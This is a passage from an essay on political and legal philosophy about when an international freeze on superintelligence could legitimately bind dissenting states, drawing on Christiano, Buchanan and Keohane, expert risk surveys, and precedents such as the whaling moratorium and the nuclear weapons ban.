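| 67 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Now a simple majority is the best threshold, though two-thirds might still be best if the danger were smaller. Neither dissenters who favor a high threshold nor supporters who favor a low one can assume that theirs is always the cautious choice. A low threshold makes bans easier to pass, which may lead to too many of them.

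Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people are too uncertain about their futures for their interests to differ much, and that they aren't split into strongly opposed groups. Critics doubt that any real society meets these conditions. The world as a whole doesn't, and governments that expect to win the AI race already know they would prefer a high voting threshold for stopping it.

Supermajority rules favor the default, meaning whatever happens if a proposal fails. Suppose 60 percent of the world wants a freeze. If imposing one takes a two-thirds vote, the minority who want to keep developing the technology can block it. Now suppose a freeze is already in force and support for it has fallen to 40 percent. If lifting it also takes two-thirds, the minority who are still worried about the technology can keep the freeze in place, although most people want it to end.

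A supermajority requirement therefore doesn't settle anything until somebody chooses the default. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires strong public support to lift a prohibition but not to impose one, which in effect makes prohibition the default. The best argument for this is that a mistaken launch could be irreversible, while the best argument for the opposite default is that a freeze would use force against people who haven't yet harmed anyone. A reasonable compromise might require a two-thirds vote to start a freeze and a simple majority to renew it every few years. This would protect dissenters at the start and prevent a minority from keeping the freeze going after most people had turned against it.

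### Decisions that outlast the voters

People can put up with losing a vote partly because they may win the next one. A freeze that could never be lifted would take that hope away. By Christiano's reasoning, a majority can't claim authority based on equal votes and then deny later voters an equal say over the same question.

A freeze could make its opponents a persistent minority even if it allowed later votes. Mara might want to show that a superintelligence could be safe, but a broad freeze would forbid the experiments that might prove her right. Public opinion could then stay the same for decades because nobody was allowed to gather new evidence. A fair freeze should therefore allow research that could change people's minds, such as safety tests on less capable systems, with the results open to both sides. That may not be enough if only building a superintelligence could settle the question,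 but the worried side could hardly agree to that test, since it would expose them all to the risk.

Losing a vote to the developers could be more final still, because nobody would vote again after a launch that killed everyone.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Unlike a power to repeal, it requires the rule's supporters to act to keep it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But Congress also set expiry dates for several of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2006 it made most of those powers permanent. Officials who have built an inspectorate may likewise find reasons to keep it.

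Regular renewal votes also carry a risk peculiar to a freeze, which is that a lapse might be irreversible. A later vote can restore most laws, but developers could stockpile chips during a freeze and launch as soon as a renewal failed. If each five-yearly vote had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of winning ten in a row would be only about 35 percent. One remedy would be to keep the freeze in force for a year after a failed renewal and then vote again. Dissenters would have to wait a little longer, but a brief political shift would be less likely to end the freeze.

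Future generations have the strongest complaint against permanence. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it during their lives but not control it afterwards. From death rates, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long. He didn't think a power to repeal was an adequate substitute, because factions and corrupt representatives can prevent a majority from using it. This objection applies well to a freeze that takes two-thirds of the world to lift.

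Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements behind, and people who benefit from them may owe something in return. Someone born in 2080 might be grateful for a freeze that had kept the human race alive. But gratitude would not oblige them to continue it if they had better evidence about the danger. They might also be poorly represented in any vote held before they were born. Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, argues that elections bias national politics toward the short term and against foreigners and future generations. He suggests adding a parliamentary chamber to international institutions to correct some of this bias. Its members could speak for people born in 2080, though they would have to guess what those people would want.

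Leaving future people a choice is easier than guessing what they would choose. A freeze with an expiry date leaves them that choice if someone preserves the scientific knowledge they would need to resume the work. Destroying the research and banning anyone from teaching it would leave them much less free, even if the freeze formally ended after 19 years.

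## When may a state be bound to a rule it refused?

Several philosophers hold that a state's refusal normally counts but doesn't always free it from a rule. Their position lies between giving every state a veto, which would let a single hold-out defeat a freeze, and letting a majority overrule anyone, which would leave small countries with little protection.

Dovia is a hypothetical poor democracy of 20 million people. Aldova and its allies have asked it to join a ten-year freeze on superintelligence, but Dovia's parliament has voted no after an open debate. Most members doubt that superintelligence is dangerous. They also expect advanced AI to save about 20,000 Dovians a year by diagnosing tuberculosis in villages without a doctor and speeding up the search for new drugs. A foreign company has offered to build an enormous data center beside Dovia's hydroelectric dam, so work that the freeze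 stops elsewhere could continue there.

### Refusing for a good enough reason

Christiano, who rejects worldwide majority rule, argues that states have a qualified immunity. Under it, other states can't impose an obligation on Dovia without its consent unless Dovia refuses for a bad enough reason.

Christiano's argument starts from "morally mandatory aims", which every state has a duty to pursue and which states can achieve only together. He lists five: keeping international peace and security, protecting people from the worst human rights abuses, avoiding global environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty, and maintaining a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have endorsed these aims in documents such as the UN Charter. Christiano contrasts them with the aims of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. He thinks the club does good work, but he is free to support another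 cause, while on his view a state is not free to opt out of preventing war.

States disagree much more about means than about these aims, which is why they keep some freedom to refuse. For Christiano, a state must explain its refusal in terms of the mandatory aims or of a "crushing or severely unfair cost", and it must offer a feasible alternative. Its reason doesn't have to be correct, as long as reasonable people could disagree about it. He rules out three kinds of refusal:

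- **Irrational:** the refusal goes against the vast majority of scientific opinion. His example is a state that rejects a climate agreement because it denies that humans are warming the planet, a belief that 97 percent of well-informed scientists regard as mistaken.
- **Unscrupulous:** the state wants to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing, or won't accept any burden at all.
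- **Self-defeating:** the state insists on its own arrangement and so wrecks one that would have worked. Christiano compares this to a group of drivers who follow their own rules of the road. Even if their rules were better, they would cause havoc unless everyone adopted them.

Other states may put pressure on a country that refuses on any of these grounds, and may perhaps coerce it, as far as that is proportionate and prudent. Dovia's position therefore depends on what it says:

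| Dovia's reason for refusing | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| "Everyone else will stop, so it's safe for us to continue" | Unscrupulous |
| "We'll join only if everyone adopts our definition of superintelligence" | Self-defeating, if the dispute would wreck a workable treaty |
| "The treaty lets rich countries keep medical AI that it denies to us" | Acceptable, if the cost is severely unfair |
| "A cap on the largest training runs would work as well and cost fewer lives" | Acceptable, if the cap is feasible |
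| "Superintelligence can't be dangerous" | Depends on how far scientists agree |

Preventing an AI catastrophe isn't on Christiano's list, although international security comes close. The moral case for adding it is easy to make, since extinction would defeat all the other aims. But Christiano supports his list partly by pointing out that states have already agreed to the aims on it, and few states have endorsed anything like a freeze. Dovia can also reply that it refused the freeze in order to relieve poverty, which is on the list.

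The climate example gives Dovia more grounds to refuse than it first seems to. Scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but Christiano notes that people still disagree about how fast, what to do, and how to share the costs. A state could accept the science and reasonably reject a particular treaty. Likewise, even if every expert thought superintelligence was dangerous, Dovia could question whether a ten-year freeze was the right response.

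Dovia has less freedom to choose an alternative. It couldn't reasonably propose to host a superintelligence laboratory under its own safety rules. The cap on training runs is a much better proposal, provided Dovia would let inspectors check its compliance.

Christiano also requires negotiations to be fair, not just free of force and fraud. States should have equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to their populations and what they have at stake. Aldova would violate this requirement if it threatened to cut off Dovia's food aid, and perhaps if it sent forty lawyers to negotiate with Dovia's three. Christiano suggests holding open conferences, because rich states don't like to be seen exploiting poor ones, and letting poor states bargain together as workers do in trade unions. He admits that full equality would require a redistribution of wealth that the world can't yet manage. Hardly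 any treaty would be legitimate if fairness had to be perfect, so the practical test is whether Dovia had a real chance to change the terms.

### Judging the institution

Buchanan and Keohane look less at Dovia's reasons and more at the body that would run the freeze. Their "complex standard" has five parts:

1. **Consent of democratic states.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution, perhaps by reaffirming its treaty from time to time.
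2. **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution doesn't persistently violate the least controversial human rights, including those to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
3. **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that states couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
4. **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. One failure they cite is the UN's Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
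5. **Openness to correction.** It gives outsiders reliable information, justifies its controversial decisions in public, and lets people challenge both its goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

Democratic consent creates a strong presumption of legitimacy but doesn't give each democracy a veto. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution for preventing unjust wars wouldn't become illegitimate just because a democracy waging one objected. Dovia's refusal would therefore weaken the freeze's claim to legitimacy but wouldn't by itself make the freeze illegitimate. The refusal would count for more if most other poor democracies also refused. Buchanan and Keohane worry that an institution that relies on democracies' consent may neglect the world's worst-off people, because democracies tend to be rich. Openness to correction is partly a remedy for this.

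A freeze that switched off diagnostic tools already in use in Dovian clinics might fail the test of minimal moral acceptability. That failure would be harder to argue if the freeze only delayed future drugs. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. So the freeze wouldn't become illegitimate merely because its managers didn't supply Dovia with medicine. Dovia's best argument is about comparative benefit. A complete freeze is hard to justify if a cap on training runs would remove most of the danger and cause far fewer deaths.

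Openness is difficult for a freeze, since inspectors couldn't publish instructions for building the systems they found. They could still publish how many sites they inspected, why they closed some, and how they handled complaints. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car.

An institution that falls short on acceptability, benefit or integrity may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. That is sensible, but supporters of a freeze could abuse it by comparing a corrupt inspectorate with extinction, which makes almost any corruption look tolerable. The right comparison is with a less corrupt inspectorate, if one is feasible.

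Christiano objects that Buchanan and Keohane don't explain why anyone should obey an institution's mistaken orders, even if it usually does good. Buchanan and Keohane argue that institutions can coordinate states only if the states treat the rules as binding in advance. This is a good reply for a freeze, because a limit that each country kept only when it agreed would hardly constrain anyone. But inspectors would need a further argument to justify forcing their way into a data center, because Buchanan and Keohane's standard is for institutions that mostly don't use force.

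### Following your own reasons better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgment. Christiano illustrates this with taxes. You already have a reason to pay your fair share, but you would often get the amount wrong if you worked it out yourself, so you do better by paying what the tax office asks.

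Dovia already has a strong reason to protect its citizens' lives. If an international agency knew much more than Dovia's officials about which training runs could get out of control, Dovia would protect its people better by following the agency's limits. The agency could then have authority over Dovia without Dovia's consent. But knowing about AI doesn't make the agency better at deciding how many deaths from tuberculosis are worth accepting to avoid a small risk of extinction. It might therefore have authority over the size of training runs but not over whether to have a freeze.

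Raz's test is whether Dovia would do better by obeying, judged by the reasons it really has, so Dovia could be under an authority that it sincerely rejects. Aldova would say that it is, and Dovia would say that Aldova had misjudged the danger. The test specifies what would make one of them right, but it doesn't settle which one is. An agency could earn trust by correctly predicting smaller accidents, though that would be weak evidence that it was right about extinction.

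Christiano also has a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because if he refused, a more committed scientist would run it better. He has most reason to obey orders, because that lets him keep the job and slow production. Yet the Nazis surely have no rightful authority over him. In the same way, if Beresk's secret police enforced the freeze, Dovia might save lives by obeying them, but that wouldn't give the police a right to command it.

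Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, adapts Raz's view to international law. She thinks it gets its authority mainly from coordinating states that reasonably disagree about how to act together. But she lets democracies refuse consent as an exception, because people hold power to account mainly through democratic states, and because equal consent helps small states resist domination by large ones. Dovia could use this exception, but Beresk's dictator could not. The exception doesn't extend to basic human rights. Besson also expects consent to be free, fair, informed and unbiased. If the same goes for refusals, Dovia's parliament would at least have to seriously consider the evidence before voting no. Lefkowitz gives consent less weight. He thinks an institution can have some legitimacy just by helping states act on their reasons, even if it is undemocratic and no fair agreement created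 it.

### Do the experts agree?

Dovia's doubts would be irrational by Christiano's standard only if the vast majority of experts rejected them. Recent surveys show widespread concern about advanced AI, but far less than 97 percent agreement.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

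Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those who rated misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, gave it on average about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These figures are less alarming than they look, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses, about the cost of a very severe hurricane. When the experts each chose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks, no more than 27 percent chose any one risk.

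Researchers mention extinction less often when survey questions are open-ended. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only about 3 percent mentioned a threat to human existence. Some of the others may still think extinction is possible but worry more about fraud or unemployment.

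Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two opposed camps among 111 AI experts, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many participants didn't know basic concepts in AI safety, which is a reason to give some of the doubters' opinions less weight. But people can be right about a danger without knowing the specialists' terms for it.

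An older and larger survey found that some researchers were both hopeful and worried about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 percent of the 2,778 researchers who replied in 2023 thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other skeptics declined too, the survey overstated the field's concern.

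If Dovia's parliament says that superintelligence can't be dangerous, most experts probably disagree, but not the overwhelming majority that Christiano's standard for irrationality requires. If it says that disaster is possible but unlikely, most experts would agree. Either way, its doubts aren't irrational by that standard.

### Is a small chance enough?

Supporters of a freeze can reply that this standard is the wrong one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says there is "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Experts can agree on that without thinking catastrophe is likely. Suppose engineers disagreed about whether Dovia's dam had a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of bursting and drowning a town across the border. Dovia couldn't reasonably use their disagreement as grounds for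 refusing to lower the water.

This is a strong argument, but its force depends on how much the freeze would reduce the danger and how much harm it would do. If Dovia is right about the technology's benefits, a ten-year freeze would lead to the deaths of 200,000 Dovians, or 1 percent of the population. Counting only Dovians, the freeze would be expected to prevent more deaths than it led to if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point.

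Nobody has measured how much a freeze would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The closest figure is the 8-point gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's risk estimates for rapid and slow progress. This may overstate the effect, because rapid progress might resume after ten years. If a catastrophe killed only the minimum 10 percent of people, removing 8 points of risk would save 160,000 Dovians on average, fewer than would die because of the freeze. If it killed everyone, the freeze would save 1.6 million on average. So even someone who accepts the experts' estimates can't be sure the freeze is good for Dovia.

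But Dovia's refusal would also endanger everyone else, so Dovia would have a better case for refusing if its discoveries were likely to save lives everywhere and not only at home.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly asks how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent and continue to build. Dovia could cite them as well-informed people who don't treat such a risk as a reason to stop. This comparison isn't very persuasive, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival, whereas Dovia is refusing a joint stop.

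This kind of argument could also justify too much. Beresk's dictator could claim a 1 percent chance that Dovia's free press will start a nuclear war, and demand that Dovia censor it. To exclude cases like this, the risk estimate must come from a broad range of independent experts who can explain their reasons, and the restriction must be no harsher than the danger requires.

I think even a modest risk of extinction makes it unreasonable for Dovia to host a superintelligence project while other countries have agreed to stop, but it doesn't require Dovia to accept every term of the treaty. Dovia could still demand an exemption for medical AI, a shorter freeze, or help in treating tuberculosis. Its neighbors could insist on inspecting the data center while they negotiated the rest.

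### A judge in its own cause

Christiano says "the community of states" must judge whether a refusal is unreasonable. In practice, the judge would probably be the coalition that wants the freeze, and its members might have other motives. Aldova might want to protect its lead in AI or stop Dovia from competing for investment. Christiano himself sees a danger of "neo-imperial imposition" when powerful states pressure weaker ones.

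If either Dovia or the coalition alone decided whether Dovia's refusal was reasonable, it would be judging its own cause, which is a reason to find a third party. Dovia and the coalition could each appoint a third of a panel, and those members could choose the rest from countries without a major AI company. Scientists on the panel could estimate the danger, and other members could decide whether the burdens were fair. Every member would have a personal interest in avoiding extinction, but so would every Dovian, so the panel only needs to be free of any special interest in who wins the AI race.

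Outside scrutiny would help too. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when many journalists, campaigners and scientists each know part of what an institution is doing, its officials can't predict when someone will put the parts together, which gives them a reason to behave well. Scrutiny may work less well for AI than for pollution or human rights, because companies and security agencies keep so much secret.

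The coalition should also submit to its own rules first. If Aldova closed its superintelligence laboratories and let Dovian scientists join the inspections, Dovia would have much less reason to suspect a plot to hold it back. The severity of a penalty should depend on how sure the panel is. Suspending sales of advanced chips to Dovia is easy to reverse if the panel is wrong, but bombing the data center is not. Cutting off food or vaccines would be disproportionate however sure the panel is, because it would punish people who have no control over the project.

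A panel takes time, and Dovia's guests might be weeks away from switching on a dangerous system. In that case, the coalition would have to judge for itself, as police do when they break down a door without waiting for a court. It could disconnect the data center's power, submit its evidence to the panel at once, and agree in advance to pay for the damage if the panel ruled against it.

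## How has international law treated states that objected to a ban?

Under existing law, Dovia would rarely have to defend its refusal to a panel, because a state that rejects a new rule is usually not bound by it. Governments have used some exceptions to this principle to restrict weapons and chemicals. They have also voted to ban whaling, human cloning and nuclear weapons while the countries most committed to them objected or stayed away.

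### Treaties, custom and peremptory norms

Most international rules come from treaties. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) cites Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, under which a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state "without its consent". A government may decline to ratify a treaty even after negotiating it and voting for its text. If every other country joined a freeze, Dovia's data center would still be lawful.

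Custom is a second source of law. A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats custom as binding on all states except persistent objectors, which are states that openly and consistently objected to a rule while it was forming. A state that starts objecting later is bound, and so is any state that comes into existence later, as the legal scholar Guzman points out in *Against Consent* (2011).

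Dovia has objected to the freeze from the start, so it could probably use this exception. It might not need to, because a customary rule against superintelligence would form slowly. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and if a country can't build one, the fact that it hasn't doesn't show that it thinks the law forbids it.

Peremptory norms bind every state, including persistent objectors, and no treaty can override them. In 2022 the International Law Commission concluded that a norm can reach this status if "a very large and representative majority" of states accepts it as one that allows no exceptions. The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* gives the Commission's non-exhaustive list of eight. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The other two are the basic rules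 of humanitarian law and the right to self-determination, and none of the eight concerns a technology.

The majority test worried some governments. In *UNGA 77*, the Holy See Mission asked who would decide that a majority was "very large" or "representative", and why anyone should disregard a persistent objector. Another delegate in the UN debate welcomed the word "representative", saying that numbers alone shouldn't be enough. A 2023 draft UN resolution merely took note of the conclusions and of governments' comments on them.

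If 180 states declared that building superintelligence violated a peremptory norm, and the United States and China disagreed, the majority would be very large but would exclude the two countries with the most advanced AI. Lawyers could argue for years about whether it was representative.

A ruling that overrides an objector may also change little in practice. Helfer describes a 2002 decision in which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that a peremptory norm prohibited executing people for crimes committed before age 18. The United States had always objected to such a rule, but the Commission disregarded its objections. The following year, Oklahoma executed a man for murders he committed at 17. Such executions stopped in 2005 because the US Supreme Court found them unconstitutional.

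### Orders from the Security Council

When states join the United Nations, they agree to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions on peace and security. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes it.

For decades, until the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council used this power only in particular conflicts. At the time of the attacks, only four countries had ratified a treaty against financing terrorism. Less than three weeks later, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373, which made the treaty's main provisions binding on all 191 UN members and set up a committee to monitor them. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.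 India and several other countries complained beforehand that fifteen governments were making law for everyone else, but the resolution still bound them.

Resolution 1540 is probably the best legal precedent for a freeze on private laboratories. A similar resolution could order every government to close laboratories like Mara's, and neither Corra nor Dovia could exempt itself through a domestic vote.

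Helfer rejects the argument that states had already consented to such orders by joining the UN. He argues that a government that accepts a procedure hasn't accepted every decision it may produce, and he quotes the legal scholar Christian Tomuschat, who calls such advance consent to majority decisions "a pure legal fiction". That seems a little strong, since Dovia knew when it joined that the Council could give orders, but it could hardly have foreseen one about training AI.

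Helfer also explains why states might obey a rule they never accepted, distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, each government wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. Terrorism is often like this because terrorists look for the country with the weakest controls, so a country gains more from tightening its own controls if no other country leaves a gap. The second is the prisoner's dilemma, where he expects imposed rules to work badly unless states have some other reason to comply.

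A freeze would involve both. Most governments would be glad to stop a private company from losing control of a dangerous AI, wherever it was. But a government that expected to win the AI race would be tempted to cheat even if everyone else had stopped. A Council order might therefore close Mara's laboratory but do little about a secret program run by an army.

The veto is a more basic limit, because it leaves the Council with the most power over the countries least likely to build a superintelligence. The Council could bind Dovia, but the United States or China could veto any order that applied to its own laboratories. Guzman cites a count of 477 binding Council resolutions since 1946, only 21 of them from the Cold War. Nearly all dealt with particular places, and with few exceptions the targets were small, weak or unpopular states.

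Even a weak country can defy the UN Security Council. In October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council unanimously ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests.

### Changing a treaty by majority vote

States sometimes agree to a treaty that a majority can later tighten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the timetable for a chemical already covered. The new timetable binds all members without a new ratification. Members must seek consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the industrialized countries voting and a majority of the developing countries voting.

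Suppose 40 industrialized and 100 developing countries all vote. A proposal needs 94 votes, including at least 21 from the industrialized countries and 51 from the developing ones. The developing countries could reach 94 by themselves, but they would still need the votes of 21 industrialized countries to pass anything.

A freeze could use a similar rule. As chips and algorithms improve, a limit on training runs that was safe one year might be too loose the next, and waiting for every parliament to ratify a lower limit could take too long. The two groups might be countries with an advanced AI industry and countries without one. Neither group could then overrule the other, but the two together could still overrule a single country.

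Helfer notes that certain changes to the International Monetary Fund's rules bind every member, even those that objected, once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the voting power, approve them. Voting power is unequal, and the United States, with over 16 percent of the votes, can block any such change by itself.

*Collective Decision Making in International Governance* calls the regular conferences of a treaty's members "international legislatures", but the term overstates how boldly they act. Until at least 2005, the Montreal Protocol's members made every adjustment by consensus. Helfer concludes that nobody has tested these conferences' voting rules in a serious disagreement. Those rules also can't bind Dovia until it joins the treaty.

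### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission put a serious disagreement to a vote. A 1946 treaty lets its members set catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. In July 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The majority was 78 percent, and two more votes against would have defeated the measure. The seven opponents were Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union.

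States that voted against the moratorium on commercial whaling could avoid being bound by it, because any member of the International Whaling Commission that formally objects within 90 days is exempt. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. The moratorium therefore bound Brazil, Iceland and South Korea, which had voted against it but not objected, along with every member that had voted for it.

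The three countries that most wanted to continue whaling all did so despite the moratorium. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, which the treaty allows. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Several members refused to recognize the reservation.

Japan withdrew its objection to the ban on commercial whaling after the United States threatened to shut its boats out of American fishing waters, but American boats took over those waters within a few years anyway. Japan then gave its whalers permits under a clause of the whaling treaty that allows whaling for science, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling program was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan left the International Whaling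 Commission on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next day, though only in its own waters.

The whaling moratorium worked even though some states kept whaling. Together, those states now kill fewer than 1,500 whales a year, compared with the tens of thousands killed each year at the height of industrial whaling. A whale population can survive a small hunt, so the ban could save most whales without stopping every whaler.

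The moratorium also shows how a supermajority rule can keep a temporary measure in force. Members promised to review it by 1990 and consider new catch limits. But lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, just as imposing it did, and its opponents have never had that many.

### Human cloning

The United Nations tried to ban human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a baby. Almost every government agreed with that aim, but the United States and others also wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several Asian countries allowed. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision, and the attempt to write a treaty later failed.

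In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members didn't vote, so only 44 percent of the UN's members voted for the declaration.

The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning wasn't binding on any state, because General Assembly declarations of this kind are recommendations. Britain, China and South Korea said it wouldn't change their policies on research. Less than three months after it was adopted, scientists at Newcastle in England announced that they had cloned a human embryo. The declaration did little even in countries that had voted for it. The United States voted for it, but in 2013 scientists in Oregon became the first to make stem cells from cloned human embryos.

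By insisting on a ban that covered both embryo research and reproductive cloning, supporters of the wider ban lost a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone opposed. They may have thought that embryo research was just as wrong and that a narrow treaty would have seemed to permit it. Campaigners for a freeze face a similar choice. More governments might join a treaty against superintelligence if it didn't also cover all frontier AI, but a narrow treaty is no use if, as Kaplan says, nobody can tell the two apart.

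### The nuclear weapons ban

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nine nuclear-armed states, which govern about 46 percent of the world's people, did not take part, and neither did most of their allies.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. They may not develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons. None of them has nuclear weapons now, although South Africa and Kazakhstan once did. On the day of the vote to adopt the treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they didn't intend ever to join and would reject any claim that it contributed to customary law. A state must make this kind of objection early to qualify as a persistent objector.

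Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons. That may happen over several decades, but so far no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of the ban.

The nuclear weapons ban is the closest of these to a freeze that most of the world supports and the leading AI powers reject. Such a freeze would legally bind only the countries that weren't going to build the technology. The nuclear ban also shows how much hold-outs matter. A British laboratory that clones an embryo for research doesn't endanger anyone in a country that bans cloning, but nuclear-armed states can kill people in countries that have given up the bomb. People have lived with that danger since 1945, partly because governments can choose not to fire. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, a hold-out might cause a catastrophe by building it, without deciding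 to attack anyone.

### A moratorium that lost

The latest of these votes had the opposite result. At an October 2025 meeting in Abu Dhabi, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include both governments and private conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wildlife. According to news reports, the motion lost by a single vote. Members approved a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case.

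Neither decision legally bound governments. Even if the moratorium had passed, a country could have released engineered mosquitoes to fight malaria without breaking international law.

The IUCN counts the votes of governments and private groups separately, and a motion needs a majority of both. A ban supported by 60 percent of governments but only 49 percent of private groups would fail. This gives conservationists protection against governments that they wouldn't have at the UN, but it also lets either side block a motion.

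In this case, the people who wanted a ban lost the vote. If somebody releases an engineered mosquito that spreads across borders, they will share the ecological risk without having agreed to it. Rejecting a ban can impose consequences on people who objected, just as adopting one can, although they aren't usually called dissenters.

### Going around consent

Governments that can't get every state's consent often stop seeking it. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch studied climate change, terrorist financing, and the control of monopolies and cartels, and found that majority rule had mostly not replaced consent in international law. But governments were increasingly working outside international law, through informal arrangements and unilateral measures. Consent counts for less in these, and a few powerful states often dominate them.

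An American court ruled in 1945 that US law could apply to foreign companies whose cartel agreements affected the American market. European authorities later claimed similar powers, and attempts to negotiate worldwide rules failed. A company in Dovia might therefore have to follow American rules on price-fixing even though Dovia never agreed to them.

Much of the pressure over terrorist financing comes from the Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members that the largest rich democracies founded in 1989. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, including non-members. It can't fine them, but foreign banks become wary of doing business there, which can do more harm than a fine.

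A freeze could come about in the same way. If the United States and China agreed to stop developing superintelligence, they could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that didn't follow their rules, and press their allies to do the same. Nobody would have to sign a treaty. Dovia would keep its legal right to refuse, but it couldn't get the chips for its enormous data center.

This would probably work better than a treaty that both countries ignored. It would also be hard for Dovia to challenge, because Dovia would have no institution to complain to and no vote to take part in. Benvenisti and Downs write in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* that Krisch sees in such arrangements "a loss of control for all but the most powerful players".

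Benvenisti and Downs doubt that small states have lost as much as this suggests, arguing that consent never did much to restrain powerful states. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on the terms of a software update, because a country can't risk being left out. They also see an advantage in the change, because once a powerful state stops pretending that everyone has agreed, others can demand its reasons and a chance to be heard.

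This is partly true, but a formal right to refuse is still worth having. If a treaty needs Dovia's signature, Dovia can ask for medicines or a shorter freeze in return. If the great powers only need to withhold chips, they can hear its objections without acting on them.

### The case against consent

Guzman thinks international law gives consent far too much weight. Suppose cleaning up its factory pollution would cost a country a net $3 billion and benefit its neighbor by $10 billion. The two together would be $7 billion better off, but the polluter can refuse. Requiring consent blocks every change that makes even one state worse off, including many that would do far more good than harm.

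The neighbor could pay the polluter, say, $5 billion to agree, and both would gain. Such a deal is fairly easy between two countries but very difficult among 190, since each may hold out for a larger payment or hope to benefit without joining. Guzman also denies that unanimity makes rules legitimate. Most people would call a national parliament undemocratic if it could pass a law only when every member agreed.

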